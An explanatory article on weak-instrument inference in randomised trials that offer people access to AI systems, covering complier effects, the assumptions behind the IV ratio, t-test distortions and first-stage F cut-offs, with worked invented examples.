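# Weak-instrument inference in randomised trials of AI access

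## What a trial of AI access can estimate

An uplift trial is a randomised trial that measures how much an AI system changes what people achieve, such as how fast they write code or how well they answer exam questions. Researchers can rarely make people use an AI system, so many of these trials randomise access instead. One group receives a login or permission, the other does not, and each participant decides whether to use the system. To estimate the effect of using the system, rather than of being offered it, economists use instrumental variables (IV), methods that use random variation in one variable, the instrument, to estimate the effect of another. In these trials the instrument is assigned access.

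The method works less well when the offer has little effect on use. Suppose a trial offers an AI system to a few hundred people, a tenth of them use it, and the results table shows a large, statistically significant effect of use. Whether a reader should trust that result depends on what the trial can estimate and how the significance test works.

### The effect of the offer

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials, and define such trials as measuring the effect of "access to or use of" language models. Access and use have different effects as soon as somebody with access leaves the system alone. Write Z for assigned access (1 in the offered arm, 0 in the control arm), D for use and Y for the outcome. The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is the difference in average outcome between the arms as assigned,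 whoever used the system:

ITT effect = average Y in the offered arm − average Y in the control arm

Noncompliance is one-sided when some people offered the system do not use it and no control does, and two-sided when some controls also use it. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with one-sided noncompliance at a large public hospital in China, with over 10,000 outpatient visits. Patients in the offered arm could consult a chatbot before their appointment, and 17.1% of them did. The researchers measured use from the chatbot's own logs, so a control patient who typed the same symptoms into ChatGPT would count as a non-user. Noncompliance may therefore be two-sided if the treatment is defined as AI advice in general.

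Participants in the control group can often use an equivalent AI system on their own. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 84% of the treated group used an optional assistant. The researchers estimated control-group use at 13% by searching saved snapshots of the controls' answers for emojis, bullet points, pasted chatbot text and sudden jumps in word count. A firmer ban can reduce control-group use. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial with college students, 1% of the group forbidden to use AI used it anyway, and permission raised use by 61 percentage points.

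Comparing users with non-users, regardless of arm, undoes the randomisation, because people choose whether to use the system and that choice may be correlated with the outcome. In the hospital trial, take-up was higher among first-time visitors, and physicians prescribe less and test more at first visits anyway. Physicians would therefore tend to prescribe less to users than to non-users even if the chatbot had no effect. A per-protocol analysis, which drops everyone who departed from their assignment, has the same problem.

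The ITT effect avoids this, since chance alone decided who got the offer. But *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that it may not generalise well beyond the trial. People outside the trial may take up the treatment at a very different rate, and the effect of the offer changes with that rate. A company that plans to build an AI system into everyone's daily work therefore learns little from the ITT effect if most people in the trial ignored the offer.

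### From the offer to the effect of use

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, helped establish an approach to noncompliance that sorts people by what they would do under each assignment.

| Type | Uses AI if offered access | Uses AI if not offered access | Contribution to the ITT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | The effect of use |
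| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | None |
| Never-taker | No | No | None |
| Defier | No | Yes | Minus the effect of use |

The last column presumes that access matters only through use. Suppose also that there are no defiers, and let c be the share of compliers and a the share of always-takers. Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of types, apart from chance. Always-takers and never-takers behave identically in both arms and cancel out of the difference in outcomes, which leaves

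ITT effect = c × average effect of use among compliers

Take-up is c + a in the offered arm and a in the control arm, so the difference in take-up is c. Dividing one difference by the other gives the IV estimate:

IV estimate = ITT effect ÷ difference in take-up

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved the general result and named the quantity the local average treatment effect (LATE). A plainer name is "complier effect". The denominator, the effect of assigned access on use, is called the first stage.

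In the hospital trial, the offer lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of about 87%. Dividing by 0.171, the offer's effect on take-up, gives the 27-point effect of use that Chen and colleagues report. Because take-up was low, this estimate is almost six times the ITT effect. With take-up of 84% in one arm and 13% in the other, it would be only 1.4 times the ITT effect.

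Use can be a matter of degree. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service agents at Alibaba, measures it as the share of an agent's chats on a given day in which the agent used the assistant. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) notes that the ratio is then a weighted average of individual effects per unit of use.

### What the ratio assumes

Anyone can divide two numbers. For the result to be a complier effect, four assumptions have to hold, on top of the usual one that one participant's assignment does not affect another's outcome. (The hospital researchers checked for such spillovers. They had randomly picked some physicians whose patients never got the chatbot, and outcomes for those patients did not differ significantly from outcomes for the control patients.)

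Random assignment is the easy assumption to meet, because the researchers carry it out themselves. If the chance of being offered access differs between groups of participants, such as two offices, the analyst must adjust for the group. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) shows that the ordinary IV regression with group controls then no longer estimates the plain complier effect, because it gives extra weight to groups split more evenly between the arms. The paper re-analyses a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon. In the full sample, the regression and a direct estimate of the complier effect agreed, at about one extra outpatient visit in six months. Among 58 people in three-person households, the direct estimate was 4.0 visits and the regression gave 2.8. The hospital trial offered access to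 half of each physician's patients, so this reweighting should matter little there.

Relevance means that assigned access changes use. In theory any nonzero difference is enough, but in practice a small difference measured with a lot of noise makes inference unreliable. The usual measure of instrument strength is the first-stage F, which is the squared ratio of the difference in take-up to its standard error. The hospital trial had take-up of 17% and an F above 1,100 because it included thousands of visits.

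Under the exclusion restriction, assigned access affects the outcome only through use. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, regards this as the most critical of the assumptions and typically the most controversial. Randomisation does not ensure it. A never-taker who receives a login and ignores it must do exactly as well as they would have done without one, and a training session bundled with the login could easily violate this. Data can sometimes contradict the assumption. Imbens points out that when the outcome is a yes or a no, the ITT effect cannot be larger than the difference in take-up if the assumption holds, because the effect on each complier is at most one. The hospital result is within this limit, with an ITT effect of 4.6 points and a take-up difference of 17.1 points, but this is weak evidence for the assumption because many violations would also leave the ITT effect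 within the limit.

Monotonicity rules out defiers, people who would use AI only if the trial denied it to them. Under one-sided noncompliance it holds automatically, because nobody in the control group uses the system. Otherwise, it is usually plausible when the trial offers access. If it fails, the estimates can be badly misleading. For example, if 15% of participants are compliers who each gain 0.2 from AI and 5% are defiers who each gain 0.6, the two groups cancel out, and the ITT effect and the IV estimate are both zero even though AI helps everyone in both groups.

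### Who the compliers are

In a one-sided trial everyone who uses the system is a complier, so the analyst can describe the compliers in the offered arm. The chatbot's users were disproportionately young, male and employed. The control arm also contains compliers, who would have used the chatbot if they had been offered it, but the analyst cannot identify them. With two-sided noncompliance, even the users in the offered arm include both compliers and always-takers.

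Compliers can be a small share of the people in a trial, as in a flu vaccination trial that Imbens works through. The researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging vaccination. Of the 2,861 patients, an estimated 19% would have had the vaccine with or without the letter and 69% would not have had it either way, which leaves 12% compliers. The letter lowered flu-related hospitalisation by 1.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1), and the IV estimate for the vaccine was a reduction of 12.5 points (standard error 9.0). Both standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation ignores the grouping of patients by physician.

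Some critics doubt that such an estimate is worth having. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". The trial's design determines who the compliers are, and a different letter would have produced a different group. Imbens replies that IV is a second-best analysis. If a drug trial had enrolled only men, a sensible researcher would report the result for men and acknowledge the limitation. An estimate for compliers has much the same limitation, except that the researcher cannot identify all of them. Imbens would also report the ITT effect and bounds on the average effect for everybody. For the vaccine, those bounds run from −0.24 to 0.64, which is too wide a range to be very informative.

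The objection has some force for AI. People who take up an optional system may be the ones with most to gain from it, in which case the complier effect overstates what AI would do for the rest. Or they may be the ones who already know how to use it. The complier effect may then overstate what untrained colleagues would gain from a mandatory roll-out, or understate it if the skilled users had little left to gain. The effect is also specific to one offer at one time, because an employer who sends reminders or repeats the trial a year later will draw in other people.

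### The usual standard error and t-test

An IV estimate is a ratio of two noisy numbers, and its standard error has to reflect the noise in both. The usual formula comes from the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation. Let b be the IV estimate. If the ITT estimate is off by a small amount and the difference in take-up is off by another, then b is off by roughly

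(error in the ITT estimate − b × error in the difference in take-up) ÷ difference in take-up

The variance of that expression is the squared standard error:

SE(b)² = [SE(ITT)² − 2b × Cov + b² × SE(take-up)²] ÷ (difference in take-up)²

Here SE(take-up) is the standard error of the difference in take-up, and Cov is the sampling covariance between that difference and the ITT estimate. Angrist and Kolesár give the formula in this form.

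The t-test divides the gap between b and a hypothesised effect, usually zero, by SE(b). *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) describes the textbook procedure, in which the analyst rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level when the result exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, and forms a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of b.

The level of a test is the stated limit on how often it rejects a true hypothesis, so a test with a 5% level should do so at most one time in twenty. A test is conservative if it rejects true hypotheses less often than stated and anti-conservative if it rejects them more often. Lee and colleagues call the IV t-test, as researchers ordinarily use it, anti-conservative, because the straight-line approximation can fail when the difference in take-up is small relative to its noise. Angrist and Kolesár think the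 problem is slight in most applications.

### A trial with 150 people per arm

In an invented trial, 150 people are offered access to an AI system and 150 are controls. Fifteen of those offered access use it, a take-up of 10%, and no control does. Scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 within each arm, and the offered arm averages 0.25 SD higher than the control arm. With 300 participants, the trial is larger than most of its kind. The median sample was 110 among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

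The ITT effect of 0.25 has a standard error of √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.115, so its t-statistic is 2.17 and its p-value is about 0.03. The difference in take-up is 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/150) = 0.0245, so the first-stage F is about 16.7. The IV estimate is 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = 2.5 SD. An effect that large would move an average performer above 99% of the control arm, which is reason to doubt the estimate even without knowing its standard error.

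The analyst also needs the covariance to calculate SE(b). Controls do not use the system, so the covariance comes entirely from the offered arm. It equals 0.0006 times the gap in average score between that arm's 15 users and 135 non-users. If users score 1.25 SD higher, the last two terms in the bracket cancel, and SE(b) is 0.115 ÷ 0.10 = 1.15. The t-statistic is again 2.17, and the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 4.76 SD.

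With the control average set at zero, these figures imply that non-users in the offered arm average 0.125 and users 1.375. By the exclusion restriction, never-takers among the controls should also average 0.125, so the compliers there must average −1.125 to bring the whole arm to zero. If the IV estimate is right, the system attracted people who would otherwise have done badly, and the raw gap of 1.25 between users and non-users is only half of its effect on them.

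A different gap changes the test, even with the ITT effect and take-up held fixed:

| Users' lead over non-users in the offered arm | Standard error of the IV estimate | t-statistic | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 1.31 | 1.91 | No |
| 1.25 SD | 1.15 | 2.17 | Yes |
| 2.5 SD | 0.98 | 2.55 | Yes |

The ITT t-statistic is 2.17 in every row, but whether the estimated effect of use is statistically significant in this trial depends on how 15 self-selected people happened to score relative to the rest of their arm.

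## Why the usual t-test fails when the instrument is weak

The usual standard error relies on a straight-line approximation that is poor when the instrument is weak. How unreliable this makes the t-test depends on the instrument's strength and on who chooses to use the system.

### A ratio with a noisy denominator

Write d for the ITT estimate and p for the estimated difference in take-up, so that b = d ÷ p. Both d and p are differences between averages, so in a trial of reasonable size each is roughly normal around its true value. Angrist and Kolesár treat them as exactly normal with known standard errors, which separates the weak-instrument problem from other difficulties, such as a few extreme scores. (In a trial with 15 users those other difficulties matter too.)

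The ratio of two normal quantities is not normal. Suppose the true difference in take-up is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points. One sample might give a difference of 8 points and another a difference of 1 point. The same ITT estimate of 0.1 SD then becomes an effect of use of 1.25 SD in the first sample and 10 SD in the second. In about 5% of samples the difference comes out negative and the estimate changes sign. (If no control can use the system, the difference cannot be negative, but it can still be close to zero.)

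The IV estimate b exceeds a large number M in size only when p lands within about d ÷ M of zero. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/M, so doubling M only halves it, whereas the tail of a normal distribution shrinks far faster. The tail of b is so heavy that b has no finite mean or variance. *Some Further Results on the Exact Small Sample Properties* (1990) adds that the normal approximation is inaccurate when the instrument is only weakly correlated with the treatment.

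None of this matters in practice when the instrument is strong. If the true difference in take-up is four standard errors above zero, the estimate falls below zero about three times in 100,000. Keane and Neal (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, stress that a large sample does not guarantee a strong instrument. When the first stage is barely significant, the noise in the estimated difference is large relative to the difference itself, whether the trial has 300 participants or 300,000.

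### The pull towards the ordinary regression

An ordinary regression of the outcome on use compares users with non-users, so its estimate has selection bias. IV should remove that bias, but IV with a weak instrument removes only part of it.

Suppose that in the trial with 150 people per arm, the AI system has no effect, but the tenth of people inclined to use it score 1.25 SD higher than everyone else anyway. By chance, the offered arm might contain 21 such people (14%) while the control arm contains the expected 15 (10%). Ignoring other noise in the scores, the offered arm's mean is then 0.04 × 1.25 = 0.05 SD higher, and the IV estimate is 0.05 ÷ 0.14 = 0.36 SD. If the offered arm instead contains only nine such people (6%), its mean is 0.05 SD lower and the estimate is −0.83 SD.

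Angrist and Kolesár give the general rule. Let β be the true effect of use, π the true difference in take-up, and λ the sampling covariance of d and p divided by the variance of p. In the example λ is 1.25, the users' lead. When the instrument is weak and the noise is similar in both arms, λ is roughly what the ordinary regression would report. For a given p, the median error of the IV estimate is

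(λ − β) × (1 − π ÷ p)

If the offer has no effect on use, π is zero and the median error is λ − β, which is the full bias of the ordinary regression. The IV estimate is then λ plus a variable with a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean.

This median bias shrinks quickly as the instrument gets stronger. The natural measure of strength is the population F, the expected value of the first-stage F, which equals one plus the squared ratio of π to its standard error. By Angrist and Kolesár's formula, the median bias is at most 41% of the ordinary regression's bias at a population F of 2, 5% at 5, and 0.3% at 10. They also show that discarding samples in which the first stage has the wrong sign roughly halves the median bias and barely changes the test's rejection rates.

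The standard error also changes with p, which causes more trouble. In the example, it is about 0.8 SD with 21 users and 2.0 SD with nine. The sample with 21 users, whose estimate errs towards the ordinary regression estimate, therefore also looks more precise.

### An identity linking the two t-statistics

Simple algebra shows when the t-test on the IV estimate will be more favourable than the t-test on the ITT effect. Let β₀ be the hypothesised effect of use. If it is correct, d should be close to β₀p, so a natural test divides the gap between them by its standard error:

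t_AR = (d − β₀p) ÷ s(β₀), where s(β₀)² = SE(d)² − 2β₀ × Cov + β₀² × SE(p)²

The Anderson–Rubin (AR) statistic does not divide by p, so a weak instrument does not distort it. When β₀ is zero, it equals d ÷ SE(d), the ITT t-statistic.

The usual IV t-statistic is (b − β₀) ÷ SE(b). Multiplying top and bottom by p turns it, apart from a possible change of sign, into

t_IV = (d − β₀p) ÷ s(b)

The AR statistic and the t-statistic have the same numerator. They differ only in the standard error, which is calculated at the hypothesised effect for the AR statistic and at the estimated effect for the t-statistic.

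To compare the two standard errors, write d − bp as (d − β₀p) − (b − β₀)p and take its variance, treating b as a fixed number:

s(b)² = s(β₀)² − 2(b − β₀) × ρ × s(β₀) × SE(p) + (b − β₀)² × SE(p)²

Here ρ, the degree of endogeneity, is the correlation between the sampling errors of d − β₀p and p. Let f = p ÷ SE(p) be the first-stage t-statistic, whose square is the first-stage F. Since b − β₀ = (d − β₀p) ÷ p, the quantity (b − β₀) × SE(p) ÷ s(β₀) equals t_AR ÷ f. Dividing through by s(β₀)² gives

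t_IV² = t_AR² ÷ (1 − 2ρ × t_AR/f + t_AR²/f²)

Lee and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Valid t-ratio Inference for IV"* proves this for standard errors of any common type, including clustered ones. The relation holds exactly in any sample when ρ is the estimated correlation at the hypothesised effect.

The IV t-statistic is larger than the AR statistic when the denominator is below one, which happens when t_AR/f lies between zero and 2ρ. In a test of no effect, the IV estimate is therefore more significant than the ITT effect whenever ρ has the same sign as the estimate and |ρ| is more than half the absolute value of the ratio of the ITT t-statistic to the first-stage t-statistic.

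Suppose a trial has an ITT t-statistic of 1.7, which is not significant (p = 0.09), and a first-stage F of 10. Then f is 3.16 and t_AR/f is 0.54. If ρ = 0.7, the denominator of t_IV² is 1 − 0.75 + 0.29 = 0.54, and t_IV is about 2.3 (p = 0.02). If ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1.07 and t_IV is 1.64. The IV t-statistic exceeds 1.96 once ρ is above about 0.5. The evidence that the offer affected the outcome is equally weak in all these cases, because the ITT t-statistic is the same.

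The same calculation explains the results of the earlier trial, where the ITT t-statistic was 2.17 and f was 4.08. Users' leads of 0, 1.25 and 2.5 SD correspond to ρ of 0, 0.27 and 0.53. The two t-statistics agreed in the middle row because ρ there is half of 2.17 ÷ 4.08.

The inflation is limited because, for a given ρ, the denominator cannot fall below 1 − ρ², so t_IV is at most t_AR ÷ √(1 − ρ²). The IV t-statistic can exceed the ITT t-statistic by at most 2% when ρ = 0.2, 40% when ρ = 0.7, and 129% when ρ = 0.9.

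### How often the test rejects a true hypothesis

When the hypothesis is true, t_AR is a standard normal variable. The first-stage statistic f is also normal, with mean √(F − 1), where F is the population F, and standard deviation one. Its correlation with t_AR is ρ. Because nothing else enters the identity, the test's false-rejection rate depends only on the population F and ρ. Sample size, take-up and the scale of the outcome matter only through their effect on these two numbers.

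For a test with a nominal level of 5%, the model gives these rates:

| ρ | Offer has no effect on use (population F = 1) | Population F = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% |

In the top two rows the test is conservative, and weakening the instrument makes it more so. With ρ = 0 the identity simplifies to 1/t_IV² = 1/t_AR² + 1/f², so the IV t-statistic is always smaller in absolute value than both the ITT t-statistic and the first-stage t-statistic. When a tiny difference in take-up produces an extreme estimate, the standard error is even larger. If the offer has no effect on use, t_IV behaves like a standard normal variable divided by two, and its absolute value exceeds 1.96 in about one trial in 11,000.

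With ρ = 1, a person's inclination to use the system and the effect of using it completely determine their outcome. If the offer also has no effect on use, the IV estimate equals the biased ordinary regression estimate in every sample, with a standard error of zero, so the t-test always rejects the true effect. This rejection rate falls as the instrument strengthens, and Lee and colleagues put it at 10% for a population F of 6.88. Many of the familiar F cut-offs come from calculations for this worst case.

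Angrist and Kolesár find that the t-test's false-rejection rate never exceeds 10%, however weak the instrument, as long as ρ is below 0.76 in absolute value. The test does not over-reject at all when the absolute value of ρ is below 0.565. The t-test therefore over-rejects only when the instrument is weak and endogeneity is strong.

A weak instrument more often reduces a trial's power, the probability of detecting a real effect, than it inflates false positives. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations in which weak instruments mainly caused low power and bias, with little increase in false positives. One simulation copied a well-known study of schooling and wages, with 3,010 people and a first-stage F of about 14. A conventional calculation gave a power of 61%, but the simulated test detected the effect only about 6% of the time. That simulation set the error correlation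 at 0.3, well inside the range where the t-test does not over-reject, so it could hardly have produced many false positives.

Econometricians disagree about whether a researcher may assume that ρ is moderate. Angrist and Kolesár examined three well-known economic studies and found estimates of ρ no larger than 0.47 in absolute value. They argue that large values are unusual because both the effects of interest and the selection bias tend to be modest relative to the spread of outcomes. Lee and colleagues reply that a 5% test should keep its level for every possible ρ, and that a limit of 0.565 is an extra assumption that does not follow from any econometric result. They collected IV results from 61 papers in the *American Economic Review* and could reject the hypothesis that ρ was within this limit in 18% of the specifications.

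Lee and colleagues also point out that, given the data, each hypothesised effect β₀ implies a value of ρ. If a zero effect implies a ρ of 0.7, a researcher who assumes ρ is no higher than 0.565 has ruled out a zero effect before running the test. They estimate that this would happen in about 30% of the specifications. The point is strong when the hypothesis of interest is a zero effect, because a researcher can then estimate the relevant ρ instead of assuming it. How large ρ might be in trials of AI access is a separate, empirical question.

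### False positives on one side

The identity implies that when ρ is positive, meaning that people who would have done well anyway tend to be the ones who use the system, the t-test amplifies positive results and shrinks negative ones. In the example with a first-stage F of 10 and ρ = 0.7, an ITT t-statistic of 1.7 became an IV t-statistic of 2.3, but an ITT t-statistic of −1.7 would become only −1.2.

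Keane and Neal consider the asymmetry of the t-test's rejections a more serious problem than the overall rejection rate. They simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 observations for each combination of instrument strength and endogeneity, with a true effect of zero. At a population F of 3.3 and ρ = 0.8, the test rejected about 10% of the time, and every rejection came from a positive estimate. At a population F of about 75, the overall rate was 4.9%, close to the intended 5%, but 93% of the rejections still came from positive estimates. A one-sided test for a positive effect, with a stated level of 2.5%, rejected 4.5% of the time. They calculate that the asymmetry disappears only when the population F reaches roughly 10,000.

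The t-test shows a matching loss of power. Keane and Neal also simulated true effects of 0.3 and −0.3, with ρ = 0.5 and a population F of 11. The test detected the positive effect 24% of the time and the negative one 2% of the time. If a trial of AI access had the same instrument strength and the same selection into use, the test would almost never detect that the system made people worse off. The pattern reversed at a population F of about 75, where the test detected the negative effect 78% of the time and the positive one 68% of the time.

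In *Instrument strength in IV estimation and inference*, Keane and Neal (2023) trace the problem to standard errors that are too small in the samples where the ordinary regression's bias affects the estimate most, like the sample with 21 users in the example above.

Angrist and Kolesár accept that the asymmetry exists but deny that it makes the t-test unreliable. By the conventional standard, a 95% interval is reliable if it contains the true effect in 95% of all samples, not just of those with estimates on one side. They point out that many standard procedures would fail Keane and Neal's criterion. Suppose, for instance, that numbers are drawn uniformly at random between zero and an unknown upper limit. A textbook confidence interval for the limit starts at the largest number drawn and extends upwards. It can miss only when that number is well below the limit, so all of its errors are on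 one side, yet its actual coverage exactly equals its stated coverage.

The reply is correct about what a confidence interval guarantees, but it is less reassuring for readers who want to know whether an AI system helps, and who usually treat a significant positive estimate as evidence that it does. For them, the relevant error is a false positive in the direction of the selection bias. In the normal model with a population F of 10 and ρ = 0.5, the two-sided test is slightly conservative, with a false rejection rate of about 4%, but nearly all of those rejections are positive. A symmetrical 5% test would falsely find a positive effect only 2.5% of the time. This distortion is modest, and it becomes large only if the instrument is weak and ρ is high. The AR test avoids the distortion when the null hypothesis is a zero effect, because it is then the ordinary test of the ITT effect.

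### From one poor instrument to 180

Econometricians studied the exact behaviour of IV estimates for decades before applied researchers became widely aware of the problem. *The Distribution of the Instrumental Variables Estimator and Its t-Ratio* (Nelson and Startz, 1990) showed that, with a poor instrument, the estimate can concentrate around a value that reflects feedback from outcome to treatment instead of the true coefficient. A coefficient that is actually zero can then appear highly significant. Their example had one instrument and one source of random error, which corresponds to ρ of 1 or −1, the worst case for the t-test.

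*Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation* (Bound, Jaeger and Baker, 1995) brought the issue to a much larger audience by re-examining a famous study of schooling and wages. In that study, Angrist and Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling, because school-leaving laws let people born early in the year leave with slightly less education. Some of their regressions combined quarter of birth with year and state of birth to make as many as 180 instruments. One such regression, on data from 329,509 men, estimated that a year of schooling raised wages by about 8%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with about 6% in the ordinary regression.

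Bound and colleagues then replaced each man's quarter of birth with a random one and ran the analysis 500 times. The random instruments contained no information about schooling, yet the average estimate was 6%, the same as in the ordinary regression, and the average standard error was only 1.5 points. A typical t-statistic was therefore about four. A reader could have detected the problem only from the first-stage F, which stayed close to one.

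A single random instrument would rarely have produced such a precise-looking estimate, because its chance correlation with schooling would have been slight, leaving a tiny denominator and a huge standard error. With 180 random instruments, the first stage combines 180 chance correlations. Predicted schooling then weakly tracks actual schooling, including the part that reflects ability and family background, so the second stage reproduces the ordinary regression. Predicted schooling also varies much more than it would with one instrument, which makes the standard error small. Angrist and Kolesár emphasise that the standard error usually grows with the bias when there is one instrument, but stays small despite the bias when there are many weak ones.

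The bias at a given instrument strength also grows with the number of instruments. Bound and colleagues calculate that, at a population F of about 5, the bias of IV is 2% of the ordinary regression's bias when there are two instruments and 20% when there are 200.

A trial that randomises one offer of AI access has one instrument, so it avoids the bias that comes from using many weak instruments. An analyst can reintroduce that bias by interacting the offer with office, week and job grade and using every combination as a separate instrument. The extra instruments may shrink the standard error while moving the estimate closer to what a plain comparison of users with non-users would give.

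## First-stage F thresholds, from 10 to 104.7

Researchers usually check for a weak instrument by comparing the first-stage F with a cut-off. The most familiar cut-off is 10 and the strictest is 104.7. They differ so much because the cut-off of 10 is meant to keep bias tolerably small, while 104.7 is meant to ensure that a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis no more than 5% of the time.

### The rule of 10

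Staiger and Stock (1997), in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, worked out how IV estimates behave in large samples when the population F stays small. They looked at 18 articles in the *American Economic Review* from 1988 to 1992 that used two-stage least squares, the standard IV estimator. None reported a first-stage F, but Staiger and Stock's impression was that values below 10 were common. Stock and Yogo (2002), in *Testing for Weak Instruments in Linear IV Regression*, credit them with the rule that instruments are weak if F is below 10. The rule has since become textbook advice, and Keane and Neal cite Stock and Watson's textbook, which advises readers not to worry about weak instruments once F exceeds 10.

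The original argument for the rule concerned bias. With several instruments, the average error of two-stage least squares is roughly the bias of the ordinary regression divided by the population F, so at a population F of 10 about a tenth of the bias remains. Stock and Yogo turned this into a formal test. To conclude at the 5% level that no more than a tenth of the bias remains, the observed F must exceed 9.08 with three instruments, or a threshold between 10 and 11.5 with more, so 10 is a reasonable round number by this criterion.

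The bias criterion does not apply to a trial with one offer, and so one instrument. The IV estimate then has no mean, so its average bias is undefined, and Stock and Yogo's bias table starts at three instruments. The estimate's median bias is already negligible at a population F of 10. A researcher with one instrument who cites the rule of 10 must therefore be relying on a different guarantee, about false rejections.

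### The Stock–Yogo values for one instrument

Stock and Yogo's other definition of weakness, which does apply to a single instrument, is based on false rejections. An instrument is weak if, at some degree of endogeneity, a t-test with a stated level of 5% would reject a true hypothesis more often than some tolerated rate. Their procedure assumes that the instrument is weak unless the observed F exceeds a cut-off, set so that F would exceed it only 5% of the time if the instrument were exactly on the borderline.

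| Tolerated false-rejection rate | Population F at the borderline | Cut-off for the observed F |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.88 | 16.38 |
| 15% | 2.7 | 8.96 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 6.66 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 5.53 |

The cut-offs come from Stock and Yogo, and the population values come from the normal model in the previous section. An F of 10 is above the cut-off for a maximum rejection rate of 15% but below the one for 10%. So for a trial with one offer, the rule of 10 implies that a nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis at most 15% of the time.

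These cut-offs rise steeply with the number of instruments, unlike the cut-offs for bias. For a tolerated rate of 10%, the cut-off is 19.93 with two instruments and 86.17 with 30. An analyst who interacts the offer with office and job grade to make 30 instruments cannot use 16.38, which is the cut-off for one instrument.

### From the observed F to the population F

The table has two columns for F because researchers see only the observed value, which varies from sample to sample. In the invented trial with 150 people per arm, the observed F was 16.7 and the first-stage t-statistic was 4.08. The t-statistic has a standard deviation of one, so a one-sided 95% lower limit for its mean is 4.08 − 1.645 = 2.44. Squaring this limit and adding one gives a population F of 6.9, just above the borderline of 6.88.

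In the other direction, a population F of 6.88 corresponds to a mean first-stage t-statistic of 2.42. Adding 1.645 and squaring gives a cut-off of 16.6. Stock and Yogo found their borderline population F values by simulation, which probably explains the small difference from their cut-off of 16.38.

The cut-off of 16.38 guarantees only 85% coverage, not 95%, for the interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The observed F has up to a 5% chance of passing 16.38 when the population F is below 6.88, and the interval has up to a 10% chance of missing the true effect when the population F is above 6.88. Adding the two gives an error rate of at most 15%. Lee and colleagues, who take this argument from Staiger and Stock, point out that it also requires researchers to commit in advance to reporting an interval that contains every possible effect if F falls short of 16.38.

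### Why an exact 5% test needs an F of 104.7

Adding the two probabilities is a cautious shortcut. The exact error rate follows from the identity linking the IV and AR t-statistics. In the worst case, ρ = 1, the AR statistic equals the sampling error in the first-stage t-statistic. Write f for that first-stage t-statistic and m for its mean. The identity then reduces to

t_IV = (f − m) × f ÷ m

A large t_IV therefore arises when chance makes the first stage look stronger than it is. Suppose the researcher rejects only if f exceeds a cut-off s (the square root of the cut-off for F) and t_IV exceeds a critical value c. If m is far below s, few samples pass the cut-off. If m is far above s, most samples pass, but few are significant. The rule does worst in between, where a sample that only just passes is also only just significant. Setting f = s and t_IV = c and solving for m gives

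s − m = c × s ÷ (c + s)

The worst-case false-rejection rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this gap. With c = 1.96, the rates are:

| Cut-off for the observed F | Worst-case false-rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% |
| 16.38 | 9.3% |
| 50 | 6.2% |
| 104.7 | 5.0% |

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, so an exact 5% test needs a gap of 1.645. With c = 1.96, this gap requires s = 10.23, or an F of 104.7, the value that Lee and colleagues report. In the table, the exact worst-case coverage for a cut-off of 16.38 is about 91%, so the 85% guarantee is conservative.

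By the same formula, keeping the F cut-off at 10 would require raising the critical value for t from 1.96 to 3.43, as Lee and colleagues calculate in an earlier draft. With a strong instrument, a t-test using that critical value would have a significance level of 0.06%.

Lee and colleagues also give a threshold for the population F, which researchers don't normally know. With no cut-off on the observed F, the population F would have to exceed 142.6 for the critical value of 1.96 to be safe. This threshold is higher than 104.7 because a rule with a cut-off never rejects when the observed F is low, which removes some false rejections.

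A fixed cut-off of 104.7 gives an exact test, but raising the cut-off from 50 to 104.7 discards every result with an F in between and lowers the worst-case error rate by only 1.2 percentage points. At 10% take-up, the invented trial would need about 940 people per arm to reach an F of 104.7. The tF procedure loses less information than a fixed cut-off because its critical value falls gradually as F rises.

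### A guarantee for people with no view about endogeneity

All of these cut-offs assume the worst case, in which ρ is 1 or −1, so they suit a reader who wants protection against any degree of endogeneity. A reader who is confident that |ρ| is within the limit of 0.565 needs no cut-off.

When Staiger and Stock re-examined the quarter-of-birth study of schooling and wages, they assumed that the return to a year of schooling was between 0 and 18%, instead of assuming the worst case. In their simplest specification, this put ρ between −0.51 and 0.30, and they judged the reliability of the estimates on that basis. This reasoning is legitimate if the assumed range is credible. A credible range is harder to find for a new AI system, because we may not even know whether its effect is positive or negative.

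### Which F to compute

Stock and Yogo's calculations assume that the errors have the same variance for every observation. In their lecture slides on weak instruments, Stock and Andrews (2018) call errors with unequal variances or correlation "the relevant case". Trials of AI access with one-sided noncompliance have unequal variances by design, because use varies in the offered arm and is always zero in the control arm.

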